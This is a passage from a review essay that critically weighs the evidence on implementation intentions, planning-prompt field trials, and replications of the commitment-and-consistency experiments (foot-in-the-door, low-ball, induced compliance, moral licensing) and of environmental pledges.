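Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when plans had an if-then format, when participants were highly motivated to pursue the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. Each result fits the theory. If people benefited only from thinking about how to reach the goal, it should matter little whether they wrote "If I finish lunch, then I will walk" or "I will walk after lunch on some days." The benefit of rehearsal suggests that the plan must be well established in memory, and the role of motivation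 fits Gollwitzer's claim that a plan serves a goal and loses its effect without one.

However, most of these comparisons are between studies, which usually differ in more than one respect. For example, a researcher who has participants rehearse a plan may also supervise them more closely or test them sooner. The results also fit a simpler theory, in which people remember a clear, well-rehearsed plan and then decide to follow it.

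Experiments that change the motivation are more informative. *If-then planning* describes three, with 240 students in all, in which participants had to pick a matching card as quickly as possible. One matching card always appeared early, so choosing it was fastest, but it had an unpleasant consequence. When the consequence was a burst of noise or some extra key presses, planners kept to the goal, according to the review. When it was a loss of money, both planners and people with only a goal became less likely to choose the card. A plan can evidently make people more persistent without making them follow it regardless of the consequences.

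### What plans cost

Experiments support the prediction that planners respond less to occasions their plan does not name. In an experiment that *If-then planning* also describes, Parks-Stamm and colleagues played a story to 56 students and asked them to type the first letter of every five-letter word they heard. All the students knew that "mouse" and "Laura" would occur, and some made if-then plans for those two words. The planners caught these two words more often than the other students did, 21.4 times on average against 19.7, but caught fewer of the other five-letter words, 10.6 against 12.4. Both groups caught about 32 words in total.

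If-then plans do more harm when the planned opportunity never comes. Masicampo and Baumeister asked 102 students to visit several websites and, along the way, find the actor Bill Murray's birth year on any site they liked. Some students planned to look it up when they reached the Internet Movie Database. They did better than the others if that site came up, but if they reached only Wikipedia, which would have worked just as well, they succeeded less often than students who had no plan.

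If-then plans can work in situations similar to the ones they specify. In a driving simulator, 139 British drivers met situations that tempt people to speed, such as being stuck behind a slow vehicle. Drivers who had planned for exactly those situations, or for similar ones such as stationary traffic, sped less than a control group. Plans about traffic lights turning red had no such effect, even though driving more slowly would have served the drivers' goal just as well.

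Making more than one if-then plan may reduce the plans' effect, according to *If-then planning*, which cites studies in which people planned for several snacking cues or added a "Plan B". The links between cues and responses may compete in memory, or a second option may make people less settled on the first. But in another experiment, 107 competitive tennis players prepared for a match, some of them with four if-then plans of their own choosing. Those players then performed better than players with only a goal, according to ratings by the players themselves, their coaches and their teammates. The players knew what they had planned, so their own ratings may have been generous.

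One broad plan may avoid the problem. In a study of 133 office workers, those who made if-then plans for staying active reported more activity two months later, while a control group that only ticked the obstacles and remedies that applied to them reported less. Planners who named one general obstacle, being tempted not to exercise, did about as well as those who picked specific obstacles from a list of ten. This result also relies on self-reports.

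Plans to ignore something can also backfire. In an endurance task, 62 women held two interlocked rings for as long as they could without letting them touch. Some planned to ignore the strain if the task became too strenuous. They lasted no longer than the control group and reported more exertion by the end, 9.4 against 8.2 on a scale that ran to about 10. The review suggests that trying to suppress a feeling may have kept it in mind. But three-person teams who made a similar plan held up a heavy ball for longer, so the problem may depend on the task.

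### Whether the response becomes automatic

Speed alone does not show that a response is automatic, so psychologists usually also ask whether it needs little attention, starts without a conscious decision and is hard to stop. *If-then planning* cites experiments in support of each of these features. The response to the geometric figures, for example, was hard to stop. In a brain-imaging study, 16 students had to press a special button on rare occasions during a simple task. They pressed it on 76 percent of those occasions with an if-then plan and 65 percent with only a goal. Successful responses were accompanied by activity in different parts of the front of the brain in the two conditions, and researchers associate the part that was active after planning with reactions to outside stimuli. That fits the theory, but the sample was tiny, and a brain region's usual role is only indirect evidence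 of what it was doing in a particular task.

Some prospective memory researchers think it goes too far to say that if-then plans make responses automatic. In their standard experiment, participants work on an ongoing task, such as judging words, and must remember to press a certain key when a cue appears. If a plan makes that response fully automatic, planners should catch the cue just as often when the main task becomes harder. Mark McDaniel and Michael Scullin tested this in *Implementation intention encoding does not automatize prospective memory responding* (2010). They found that planners, too, responded less reliably when the main task was harder, and concluded that planning strengthens the memory of an intention without making the response automatic.

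The two sides disagree about how much attention plans still require more than about whether plans help. A plan could make a cue easier to notice without making noticing effortless. Planners would then do better than other people at every level of distraction, but still get worse as distraction grew. The planned response would be most likely to fail when people are busiest and most need a plan.

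## Field trials of prompts to make a plan

In most experiments on if-then plans, people had agreed to take part and a researcher made sure that they formed a plan. An employer or election campaign can only prompt people to plan, with a question in a letter, phone call or online form, and many people will skip the question or not want to act. Researchers have tested such prompts in several large randomized trials, mostly using official records of what people did.

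### Voting and vaccination

Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, studied the 2008 Democratic presidential primary in Pennsylvania. They selected 287,228 registered Democrats, one per household, who had voted in no more than one primary since 2000. The control group of 228,995 people got no call. The researchers divided the rest equally among three kinds of phone call, which a commercial firm made in the three days before the election. In the reminder call, the caller mentioned the election and the duty to vote. The prediction call added a question about whether the person intended to vote. The planning call included all of this, plus questions about what time the person would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand.

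According to official records, 42.9 percent of the control group voted, compared with 43.8 percent of people assigned to a planning call. The reminder call made no difference, and the prediction call raised turnout by 0.5 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

The callers reached only 23 percent of the people they were supposed to ask about plans. If the calls had no effect on people who didn't answer, the whole 0.9-point difference must come from that 23 percent, which implies an effect on them of about 0.9/0.23, or 3.9 points. Nickerson and Rogers give 4.1 points from a fuller calculation. A psychologist will be more interested in the 4.1, but a campaign deciding whether to pay for such calls should use the 0.9, because it can't choose who answers.

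Neither figure isolates the effect of planning, because people also said whether they intended to vote and told a stranger their plans. Nickerson and Rogers acknowledge that, in the full results, even their sample was too small to separate the effect of planning from that of the question about intentions.

The effect of planning calls also varied with the number of eligible voters in a household, which the researchers had not predicted. Planning calls raised turnout by 2.0 points among people who were the only eligible voter at their address, or 9.1 points among those reached, significantly more than either of the other calls. They had no detectable effect where two or three eligible voters lived together. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters talk about the election and make plans without any prompt. To support this, they report that 22.4 percent of the sole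 voters could not say what time they would vote, compared with 18.0 percent of the others.

That gap is too small to explain the result. If the prompt helped only people without a plan, and this question identified them, the effect in larger households should have been about four-fifths of the effect on sole voters (18.0/22.4), but it was close to zero. The difference between the two groups may be partly due to chance. A later experimental study, *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout*, describes the original finding as largely unreplicated.

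Social pressure was not a concern in the flu-shot trial. Milkman and colleagues sent some employees a letter with blanks for a date and a time, which raised vaccination by 4.2 points. They sent another 734 employees a letter with a blank for the date only, which raised it by 1.5 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the date-only letter runs from −3.0 to 6.1 points, so its true effect could be as large as that of the date-and-time letter. The trial therefore leaves open whether naming a time made the difference, as the theory of if-then plans would suggest.

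A prompt can also change where people do something without increasing how many do it. The researchers could check this for 2,629 employees whose insurance claims would show vaccinations elsewhere. In this group, the date-and-time letter raised the vaccination rate at work by 6.0 percentage points and the overall rate by 5.5, so most of the extra shots at work went to people who would otherwise not have had one.

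### Gym visits and online courses

*The limits of simple implementation intentions* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018) tested a planning prompt on exercise, which people have to keep up, whereas voting or getting a flu shot takes one trip. The researchers emailed a form to members of a private gym in a Midwestern city, and 877 people completed it for $20 each. Members in the planning group saw a grid of dates and hours for the next 13 days and marked when they would work out, or "no workout". They could also receive calendar invitations for those times. The control group filled in a similar grid for the previous two weeks from memory.

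According to the gym's check-in records, the planning group averaged 2.33 visits and the control group averaged 2.62. After adjustment for earlier attendance and other characteristics, the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2 percent. Recalling past workouts might have encouraged the control group to exercise and so hidden a benefit of planning, but Carrera and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared the control group with members who had ignored the email.

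The members took the task seriously. Nine in ten planned at least one visit, and they were 21 percentage points more likely to come on a day they had planned than on another day. The comparison with the control group suggests that people had marked the days when they were likely to come anyway, and that the plans did not cause the difference. The plans were also far too ambitious, with an average of 7.04 visits.

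An online course requires effort over an even longer period. Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education*, tested several short exercises on students in large, free university courses, which most people who enroll never finish. One exercise, in a survey before the course, asked students to describe when and how they would fit the work into their lives. The study involved nearly 250,000 students from almost every country, according to Young (2020), *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*. Exercises of this type, meant to help students manage their own work, increased activity in the first few weeks but did not raise the share who completed the course.

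A trial in Ecuadorian high schools during the COVID-19 pandemic had a similar result. Asanov, Asanov and colleagues (2023), in *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning*, asked students to plan how they would study online lessons from home and to share the plan with someone in their household. In a comparison of 11,834 students, this raised an index of study time by 0.043 standard deviations, which was not significant, and scores on a knowledge test by 0.008. The lessons were part of compulsory schooling, and the average student in the control group completed 23.6 of 27, so a plan had less room to help than in a voluntary course. The study time estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.083 standard deviations, the increase produced by offering lottery tickets for finishing lessons.

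Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* summarizes a much larger gym experiment, a "megastudy" that tested 54 interventions on more than 60,000 members of an American fitness chain. Some of the four-week digital programs raised visits by 9 to 27 percent. Those gains are for whole programs, so we cannot infer from them what a planning prompt would achieve alone.

### Why the effects are smaller than in the laboratory

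Even the successful field trials found effects well below the averages in the planning literature. One likely reason is that a mass mailing reaches many people who don't want to act. Suppose a prompt works on one in five people who intend to act but otherwise wouldn't, and on no one else. It would raise the rate of action by 10 percentage points in a laboratory study where such people make up half the participants, but by only 2 points in a mailing where they make up a tenth of the recipients.

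Sheeran and Orbell asked women at a rural English medical practice to specify when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. Of these women, 92 percent attended, compared with 69 percent of a control group, according to The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry. The 23-point gap is more than five times the gap in the flu-shot trial, although both concern a single medical visit. But only half the women who received the questionnaire returned it, and those who did were already highly motivated. The study was also small, with 114 women, and if the two groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 9 to 37 points.

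People may also plan carelessly or not at all. The students who planned their Christmas reports had to hand in their plans, but nobody knows how many of the utility's employees wrote anything in the blanks. If only a third did, and the letter helped nobody else, the effect on those who made a plan would be about 12 points. But carelessness cannot explain the result at the gym, because the members' plans predicted when they came.

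Another reason is selective publication, which inflates the average effect in small studies more than in large ones. A trial with thousands of participants is expensive and informative whatever it finds, so a null result is more likely to be published. Carrera and colleagues had also registered their main question in advance.

Researchers disagree about how much selective publication has distorted the literature on nudges, the inexpensive, non-coercive interventions that include planning prompts. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* describes a 2022 meta-analysis that found an average effect of d = 0.43. Two other teams corrected for publication bias and got averages of −0.01 and 0.04. The article objects that these corrections assume true effects are distributed symmetrically around their average. If most nudges do little and a few do a lot, the published results could look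 much the same even without many missing negative findings. The figures cover many kinds of nudge, so they don't show how large the bias is in studies of planning. On either view, the original average is a poor predictor of a new planning prompt's effect.

The online-course trial gives more direct evidence that early results were too optimistic. Young reports that the researchers expected the trial to succeed easily, because the planning exercise had greatly improved completion in their own earlier studies, which had fewer courses and students. Students in those studies also had to work for weeks, so the need for repeated effort cannot explain why the gain disappeared. The early results may have been partly luck, or the exercise may have suited those particular courses. Kizilcec and colleagues conclude that extending such exercises to many different courses can reduce their average effect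 roughly tenfold.

### Single acts and repeated effort

The trials suggest that prompts help most with a single act at a known time and least with effort that people must sustain. One possible reason, based on Gollwitzer's theory, is that a plan links one response to one cue, such as voting to eight o'clock on Tuesday. A voter who misses the day has no other chance, but a gym member who skips Tuesday can go on Wednesday. If she does go on Tuesday, she may then skip a Wednesday visit she would otherwise have made, so she follows the plan without going more often.

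Carrera and colleagues mention other differences. Many people have a routine of exercising or not exercising, and in the study past attendance predicted later attendance better than the plans did. A person planning repeated visits must also decide how often to go, and she may become discouraged if she plans seven visits and soon falls behind. Members were slightly more likely to come on their first planned day than on later ones, which fits the early gains in the online courses. Both results could mean that plans lose influence over time, or that people take only the first step of a long plan seriously.

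The table gives a more detailed test of this pattern. For the gym, it expresses the number of visits as a share of the 13 days.

| Trial and group | Opportunity to act | Effect of the prompt, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Flu shots, one-day clinics | One day | +7.9 (2.4 to 13.4) |
| Flu shots, longer clinics | Several days | +1.7 (−3.2 to 6.6) |
| Voting, sole eligible voter | One day | +2.0 (1.0 to 3.0) |
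| Voting, two or three eligible voters | One day | −0.4 (−1.6 to 0.8) |
| Gym visits | Up to 13 days | −2.0 (−4.4 to 0.4) |

The flu-shot letter increased the vaccination rate by about 13 percent relative to the control group, while the gym trial rules out an increase of more than 2 percent from the form. Imprecise estimates alone don't explain this difference. But the need for repetition may not be the cause, because the trials also differed in the people they studied, the form of the prompt and the behavior itself.

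Comparisons within a single trial hold more of these things constant, but they support the pattern only weakly. The flu-shot letter seems to have worked better at sites where the clinic opened for one day, but even if it worked equally well at the other sites, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The trial also did not randomly assign employees to one-day clinics. The voting trial fits the pattern less well, because everyone faced the same election day, yet the planning call had no detectable effect on people who lived with other voters.

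Prompts plausibly help mainly people who already want to act, but the evidence for this comes more from the laboratory than from these trials. Neither the flu-shot nor the voting trial measured beforehand what people wanted. Milkman and colleagues found no significant difference in the letter's effect between employees who had and had not gotten a flu shot the year before, but a past shot is only a rough guide to who wanted one. At the gym, about 60 percent of members agreed at least somewhat that they went less than they would like because they did not set aside time. The prompt did not help them either, which suggests that wanting to act is not enough to make a prompt work.

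A better test would assign some people to plan one act and others to plan many. *Do Planning Prompts Increase Gym Attendance?* (2019), a conference abstract, describes such an experiment with 780 gym members. Some planned up to 14 visits over two weeks and others planned one. Another group named up to three days when they were free, and the researchers prompted them to come on one of those days, chosen at random. Comparing attendance on that day with attendance on the other free days would show whether a plan makes a visit more likely on the planned day, even if people then skip another. Data collection ended in June 2018, according to the registration by Carrera (2018), *Do planning prompts increase gym attendance?*, but neither document gives a result. The researchers designed the comparison of total visits to detect an increase of about 20 percent, so it could easily miss a proportional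 increase the size of the flu-shot letter's.

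## Consistency experiments and their replications

The evidence for Cialdini's principle of commitment and consistency comes mainly from experiments rather than planning studies. In these experiments, people first say or do something minor, and researchers then check whether their later acts or opinions move in the same direction. The foot-in-the-door technique, the low-ball technique and induced compliance became textbook examples, but replications have supported some of them more than others.

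### Foot-in-the-door

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later the caller phoned again and asked them to let a team of five or six men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing the household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 52.8 percent agreed, compared with 22.2 percent of women who received only this much larger request. The difference corresponds to a d of about 0.84.

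Another group agreed to answer the questions, but the caller said he was only lining up respondents and never asked the questions. A third of these women accepted the large request. With 36 women in each group, chance could easily explain the difference between a third and 22.2 percent. So the experiment gives good evidence that doing a small favor makes people more likely to accept a large request, but only weak evidence that just agreeing to do one has this effect.

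*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Małgorzata Gamian-Wilk and Dariusz Dolinski) reports that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's, and describes the effects in the meta-analyses as low. The most recent pooled estimate, from *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), is an average effect of g = 0.44 (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59) in studies that asked for donations, volunteering or other help, about half the original effect. If 22 percent of people would agree without a first request, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 37 percent.

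Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski also repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine, in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to comply. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski attribute the results to how closely the procedure resembles real life. Whether people agree to let strangers search their home depends on how they regard unexpected callers, which can change within ten years even if the psychology of consistency does not. If nearly everyone now refuses such a request, an experiment of ordinary size could also miss a real effect.

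Researchers still disagree about the cause. On the popular self-perception account, a woman who has answered the questions concludes that she is a helpful person. Dolinski (2009) reports a result he considers a serious challenge to this account. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, argues that granting the first request can change people's self-image and so make them more compliant. She also suggests there may be two foot-in-the-door strategies that work in different ways. If so, we will learn little about either from a single average effect.

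### Low-ball

Isenberg and Brauer classify the low-ball technique with foot-in-the-door because both start with a small preparatory act. In the low-ball technique, however, the request stays the same and the terms get worse after the person agrees. For example, a car salesman agrees on a price with a customer, then pretends to discover that the owner would lose money and says the car will cost $500 more. The customer has only said yes, so the technique tests the effect of a statement more directly than foot-in-the-door does.

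Cialdini and three colleagues published the first experiments in 1978. In one, they asked students to take part in a study that started at 7 a.m. They told some students the time before asking for an answer, and others only after they had agreed. Of those told afterward, 18 of 34 (53 percent) complied, compared with 7 of 29 (24 percent) of those told beforehand. Both groups knew about the early start before they had to get up, so the earlier agreement probably made the difference.

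Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, combined 19 published studies with 1,749 participants. Of the people given the low-ball technique, 53.7 percent complied, compared with 32.6 percent of those who heard the full terms at the start. Burger and Caputo added up the participants across studies, which can mislead when the sizes of the two groups vary from study to study. Comparing the groups within each study before averaging gives a gap of about 22 percentage points, almost the same as their 21. A more serious weakness is that they included only articles in English-language journals and did not correct for publication bias.

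The technique seems to fail when the second request asks for much more than the first. In one study, researchers asked people to give the American Cancer Society 50 cents, $1 or $1.50, then asked those who agreed to raise the total to $2. Only 11 percent of those who started at 50 cents gave the full $2, compared with 41 percent of those who started at $1.50. When the researchers asked for $2 outright, 26 percent gave it. Burger and Caputo also found no benefit when they pooled the five comparisons in which the amount requested rose by at least half. But they chose that cutoff with the donation study in mind and included that study in the pool, so the pooled result is not an independent test.

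Burger and Caputo conclude that the technique works best when people state their first agreement publicly. They base this on two experiments by Burger and Cornelius, in which the requester interrupted some participants before they could answer the first request. These participants accepted the later, less favorable request significantly less often than those who had said yes aloud. But some of them may not have decided to agree before the interruption, so the experiments compare a spoken agreement with no clear agreement. To measure the effect of an audience, researchers would need another group that agreed in private.

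Burger and Petty found in two experiments that the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person made the second request. If participants had felt committed only to the act, the change of requester should not have mattered. They may have felt they owed the first requester something, or they may not have wanted that person to think them unreliable. Cialdini's team tested and rejected dissonance and self-perception as explanations, and preferred commitment to the act. Burger and Caputo think that commitment to the act, commitment to the person and self-presentation probably all contribute, but note that few studies have examined the process.

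### Induced compliance

Foot-in-the-door and low-ball experiments measure what people do, whereas induced-compliance experiments usually measure what people think after saying something they don't believe. In the best-known one, from 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith had students do very dull tasks for an hour and then tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. They paid some students $1 for this and others $20. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did, as dissonance theory predicts.

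Later researchers mostly had people write an essay instead of telling a lie, and varied whether they had a choice instead of how much they were paid. They asked students to argue for a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. They told some students that they were free to refuse, and simply told others to write. Dissonance theory predicts that the students who felt free to refuse would shift their opinions further toward the position they argued for.

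In a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, 30 students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. Those who freely wrote in favor of the ban changed their opinions more than the two other groups, with an effect size (d) of 2.40. But each group had only ten members, and the confidence interval ran from 1.40 to 3.37. Two meta-analyses of induced-compliance experiments found average effects (d) of 0.81 and 0.51.

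Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated this experiment with some improvements in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and expert reviewers approved the design and main analyses before data collection began. In most laboratories, students rated a tuition increase and several other policies at least a week before the main session. At that session, students read that a university committee was considering the increase and wanted arguments in favor of it.

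An experimenter then told one group to begin writing. The experimenter reminded a second group that taking part was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form saying they would get their payment or credit either way. A third group got the same reminder but wrote about other topics for future committees to look into. All three groups had up to five minutes to write and then rated the tuition increase again.

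The table gives the average ratings. The first three columns of numbers use a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers mean more freedom or more support for the policy. The last column uses a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Felt free to decline | Support after writing | Change from first rating | Felt conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
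| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Free choice made no detectable difference to opinions. The effect on support after writing was d = −0.03 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so the experiment rules out an effect close to the earlier averages. The result was much the same when Vaidis and colleagues dropped students who had refused to write or argued the wrong side. Earlier researchers usually dropped such people, which can create a false effect. Students with the strongest opinions are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change their minds, so removing them makes the remaining group look more persuadable.

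Writing the essay did change opinions modestly. Students who freely argued for the policy supported it more than those who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26, 0.18 to 0.34), but most of them still strongly opposed it. Their support rose by one point, but it also rose by about half a point in the group that had not argued for the policy, possibly because people who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to move except up.

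Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that the effect of writing "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. Students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than the others. But if discomfort had driven the change in opinion, controlling for it should have reduced the difference in opinion between the groups, and the difference grew slightly instead. Among the students who freely argued for the policy, those who felt more conflicted supported it less. This is hard to interpret because the students reported their feelings after giving their opinions. Those who had already changed their minds might have remembered less conflict, and strong opponents might have felt more conflict and also changed less.

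The students may have persuaded themselves, since anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for a policy may find some of them convincing. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule this out. They are more skeptical of self-perception theory, in which students infer their opinions from what they wrote, because it does not involve discomfort. But students could make this inference and still feel uncomfortable, so the discomfort is weak evidence against the theory. Which explanation is right also matters for interpreting versions of this task that researchers have since given to a language model.

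### The dispute over free choice

Defenders of the earlier findings have focused on the group that was told to write. Its members rated their freedom to decline at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argue that these students felt free enough to experience dissonance, and so changed their opinions too. This would explain why the two groups that argued for the policy ended up with almost the same opinions. In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) raised the related concern that people today may expect more choice because consent forms tell them that participation is voluntary.

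However, this defense works only if a freedom rating of about 4.4 already produces the full effect. The reminder raised students' sense of freedom by about two points, which should have produced at least some difference in opinion if dissonance grew steadily with freedom. In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, the replicators (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) point out that researchers have never agreed on whether the relation is gradual or all-or-nothing.

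Pauer and colleagues also reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their opinions more, which fits a gradual relation better than a threshold. Sleegers and colleagues reply that this is only a correlation, from an analysis that was not preregistered. Students who strongly opposed higher fees might have felt less free while defending them and also been less willing to change their minds. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no effect.

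To check whether the rating of 4.44 was unusual, Sleegers and colleagues collected ratings from 61 earlier studies. The rating was higher than in most of them, but nine studies had reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups, and researchers had interpreted all nine as support for dissonance theory. Because the earlier studies were small, they do not prove that the effect occurs under those conditions. But the way they were interpreted suggests that researchers had not considered such ratings a fatal flaw when the results supported the theory.

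The Harmon-Joneses proposed several other reasons for the failure, including the COVID-19 pandemic, the length of the essays and a short unrelated task at the beginning. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if the pandemic had disrupted dissonance, it should also have disrupted the effect of writing. They added that if a short task is enough to prevent dissonance, dissonance must be rare in everyday life, where people are nearly always in the middle of something.

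The small size of the earlier experiments is a stronger reason for doubt. Sleegers and colleagues reviewed 104 studies, including their own, that had varied choice and used the essay task. The others had a median of 13.5 participants per group, and none had been preregistered. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43, which is typical of social psychology. None of the earlier studies had more than 70, and with 13 or 14 the chance is below 20 percent. A literature full of significant results from studies this small would be likely only if the true effect were very large or many null results went unpublished.

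The replicators do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, which researchers have also tested in other ways, such as making people aware of their own hypocrisy. A later commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, looks for evidence outside the laboratory, in studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies. People in these situations make much larger sacrifices than a student who writes for five minutes. But researchers can rarely assign such sacrifices at random, so it is harder to separate the effects of a sacrifice from the traits of the people who accept it.

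### Evidence on moral licensing

Moral licensing is a lapse that follows a good act. In the experiments that made it well known, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) gave some participants a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. These participants then expressed more discriminatory views in an imaginary hiring decision than others did. The original effect was d = 0.87. A large replication in many laboratories found a smaller effect, d = 0.15.

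Other results have been even less stable. Sachdeva and colleagues found that people who wrote about their own good qualities, such as being fair or generous, then gave less to charity. Blanken and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no effect. Aquino and colleagues found that the same writing task made people more helpful. Conway and Peetz found that people gave less after recalling a recent good deed than after recalling a bad one, but Rotella and Barclay found the reverse when they repeated the study.

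Two earlier meta-analyses estimated the average licensing effect at about d = 0.3. Both included only studies whose researchers had predicted licensing, which left out much of the evidence for consistency. Kuper and Bott reanalyzed the data with better corrections for publication bias and found that the true average was probably much smaller and might be zero.

Ferguson and colleagues avoided that selection by including experiments regardless of what their researchers had predicted. Their first analysis covered 217 effect sizes from 31,242 people who had done, recalled or imagined something good. They found reliable licensing only in studies that measured later bad behavior, such as cheating (g = 0.25), and reliable consistency only in the foot-in-the-door studies that asked for help (the effect of 0.44 given earlier).

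A second analysis, of 132 effect sizes from 14,443 people, found that people who had done something bad tended to make up for it when they had a chance to do something good (g = 0.27, interval 0.18 to 0.37). Ferguson and colleagues found no conditions under which one bad act reliably led to another. A simple drive for consistency would make one bad act lead to another, since people who see themselves as having cheated should be more willing to cheat again.

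Ferguson and colleagues conclude that no current theory readily explains this pattern. The type of later behavior seems to matter, but studies of cheating and studies of requests for help also differ in other ways. In a foot-in-the-door study, somebody asks for help and waits for an answer, whereas a participant who can cheat may believe that nobody will notice. The pattern could therefore depend partly on whether another person is waiting for a response, but we can't tell by comparing these studies.

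### From consistent behavior to its explanation

The next table compares a well-known early result for each effect with a later estimate. The low-ball values and the first foot-in-the-door value are approximate conversions from percentages.

| Effect | Early result (d) | Later estimate (d or g) | Source of the later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | 0.84 | 0.44 | Meta-analysis of requests for help |
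| Low-ball | 0.78 | 0.54 | 19 published studies |
| Free choice in induced compliance | 2.40 | −0.03 | Multi-laboratory replication |
| Moral licensing | 0.87 | 0.15 | Multi-laboratory replication |

The later estimates for foot-in-the-door and low-ball come from pooled studies and may be inflated by publication bias, so the table probably makes both effects look somewhat more dependable than they are. Even so, people seem to act in line with what they have already said or done when someone makes a related request. The person asking is often the one who heard the first answer, and in the low-ball experiments the effect weakened when someone else asked. Much of the consistency may therefore come from a wish to keep faith with another person or to look reliable. Experiments on pledges and promises test those motives more directly.

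Dissonance is a less secure explanation than its place in textbooks suggests. Cialdini's team rejected it for the low-ball effect, and granting a small favor and then a larger one involves no obvious contradiction that could cause dissonance. In the large replication of a procedure long used to demonstrate dissonance, free choice had no effect, and discomfort did not account for the change in opinion. The theory may still be right about other situations, but few large, preregistered experiments have tested it there. If we argue that an agent will keep its commitments because people feel dissonance when they break theirs, we therefore rely on a disputed claim about people. It is also uncertain whether a language model has anything like dissonance.

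## Experiments on public pledges, promises and oaths

People may keep a commitment because they want to see themselves as consistent or because they feel obligated to whoever heard it. Researchers can separate these motives by varying who learns of a commitment, or by having people make a promise to one person and then deal with another.

### Public and private commitment

Isenberg and Brauer repeat the usual view that public commitments bind people more than private ones. Deutsch and Gerard reported an early test in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Each student said which of three lines matched another line, after learning that everyone else in the room had chosen a line that was plainly wrong. Each student faced a wrong majority 24 times.

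Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned what the others thought. One group wrote on a Magic Pad, a toy slate that wipes clean, and erased each answer after the trial. Another group wrote on an unsigned sheet of paper that they later threw away. Students in a public group signed their sheets and knew the experimenter would collect them. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, that students went along with the majority.

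| What students did with their own answer | Hidden behind partitions | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Did not write it down | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Wrote it on a Magic Pad and erased it | 3.9 | – |
| Wrote it on an unsigned sheet and kept it until the end | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Signed the sheet and handed it in | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Signing worked much better than writing on the Magic Pad, but publicity may not be the reason, because the unsigned sheet worked just as well as signing behind partitions and slightly better face to face. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who wrote on paper felt as if others could see it. A simpler possibility is that the paper kept their earlier answers in front of them, so a lasting record may have mattered as much as an audience. The experiment had only 11 to 13 students in each of these groups, too few to settle the question. It also measured whether people stood by a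 judgment, which is easier than carrying out a plan.

Deutsch and Gerard also told some students behind partitions that the most accurate groups would win theater tickets. These students, who had written nothing down, went along with the majority 12.5 times on average, about twice as often as students who weren't offered the prize, even though each error hurt their group's chances. People evidently tend to do what they think an audience expects, so an audience should strengthen a commitment only when the audience wants it kept.

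### Pledges to recycle and save energy

Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) combined field experiments on environmental pledges in a meta-analysis, *Commitment and Behavior Change*. They concluded that commitments change behavior in both the short and the long term, especially compared with no treatment, but they called the results mixed and the mechanism unclear.

*Using Commitment to Improve Environmental Quality* (Lokhorst, 2009), an earlier review, describes 11 experiments individually. Many of the treatments combined a pledge with something else, which makes an average effect hard to interpret. In one recycling project, a Boy Scout came to the door, asked residents to sign a pledge card and gave those who signed a sticker to put up at home as a reminder. Residents in this group recycled more than a control group, but the visit or the sticker could have caused some of the difference.

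In three of the 11 experiments, a commitment alone had no significant effect. One commitment did work when the researchers added weekly feedback on how much the group had recycled. Another worked when people also agreed to talk to their neighbors about recycling grass clippings. In the third experiment, a commitment reduced driving mainly among people who already felt obliged to drive less. Lokhorst concludes that commitments work more often when combined with other treatments.

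Some of the positive results also rest on weak comparisons. One team introduced a recycling program on four parallel streets and gave every household on a street the same treatment. Another assigned each treatment to one wing of a dormitory. If the street with the signed pledges had keener recyclers, or one enthusiast who persuaded the neighbors to recycle, the data would look the same as if the pledge had worked. Counting households overstates the size of the recycling study, because the researchers assigned treatments to only four streets.

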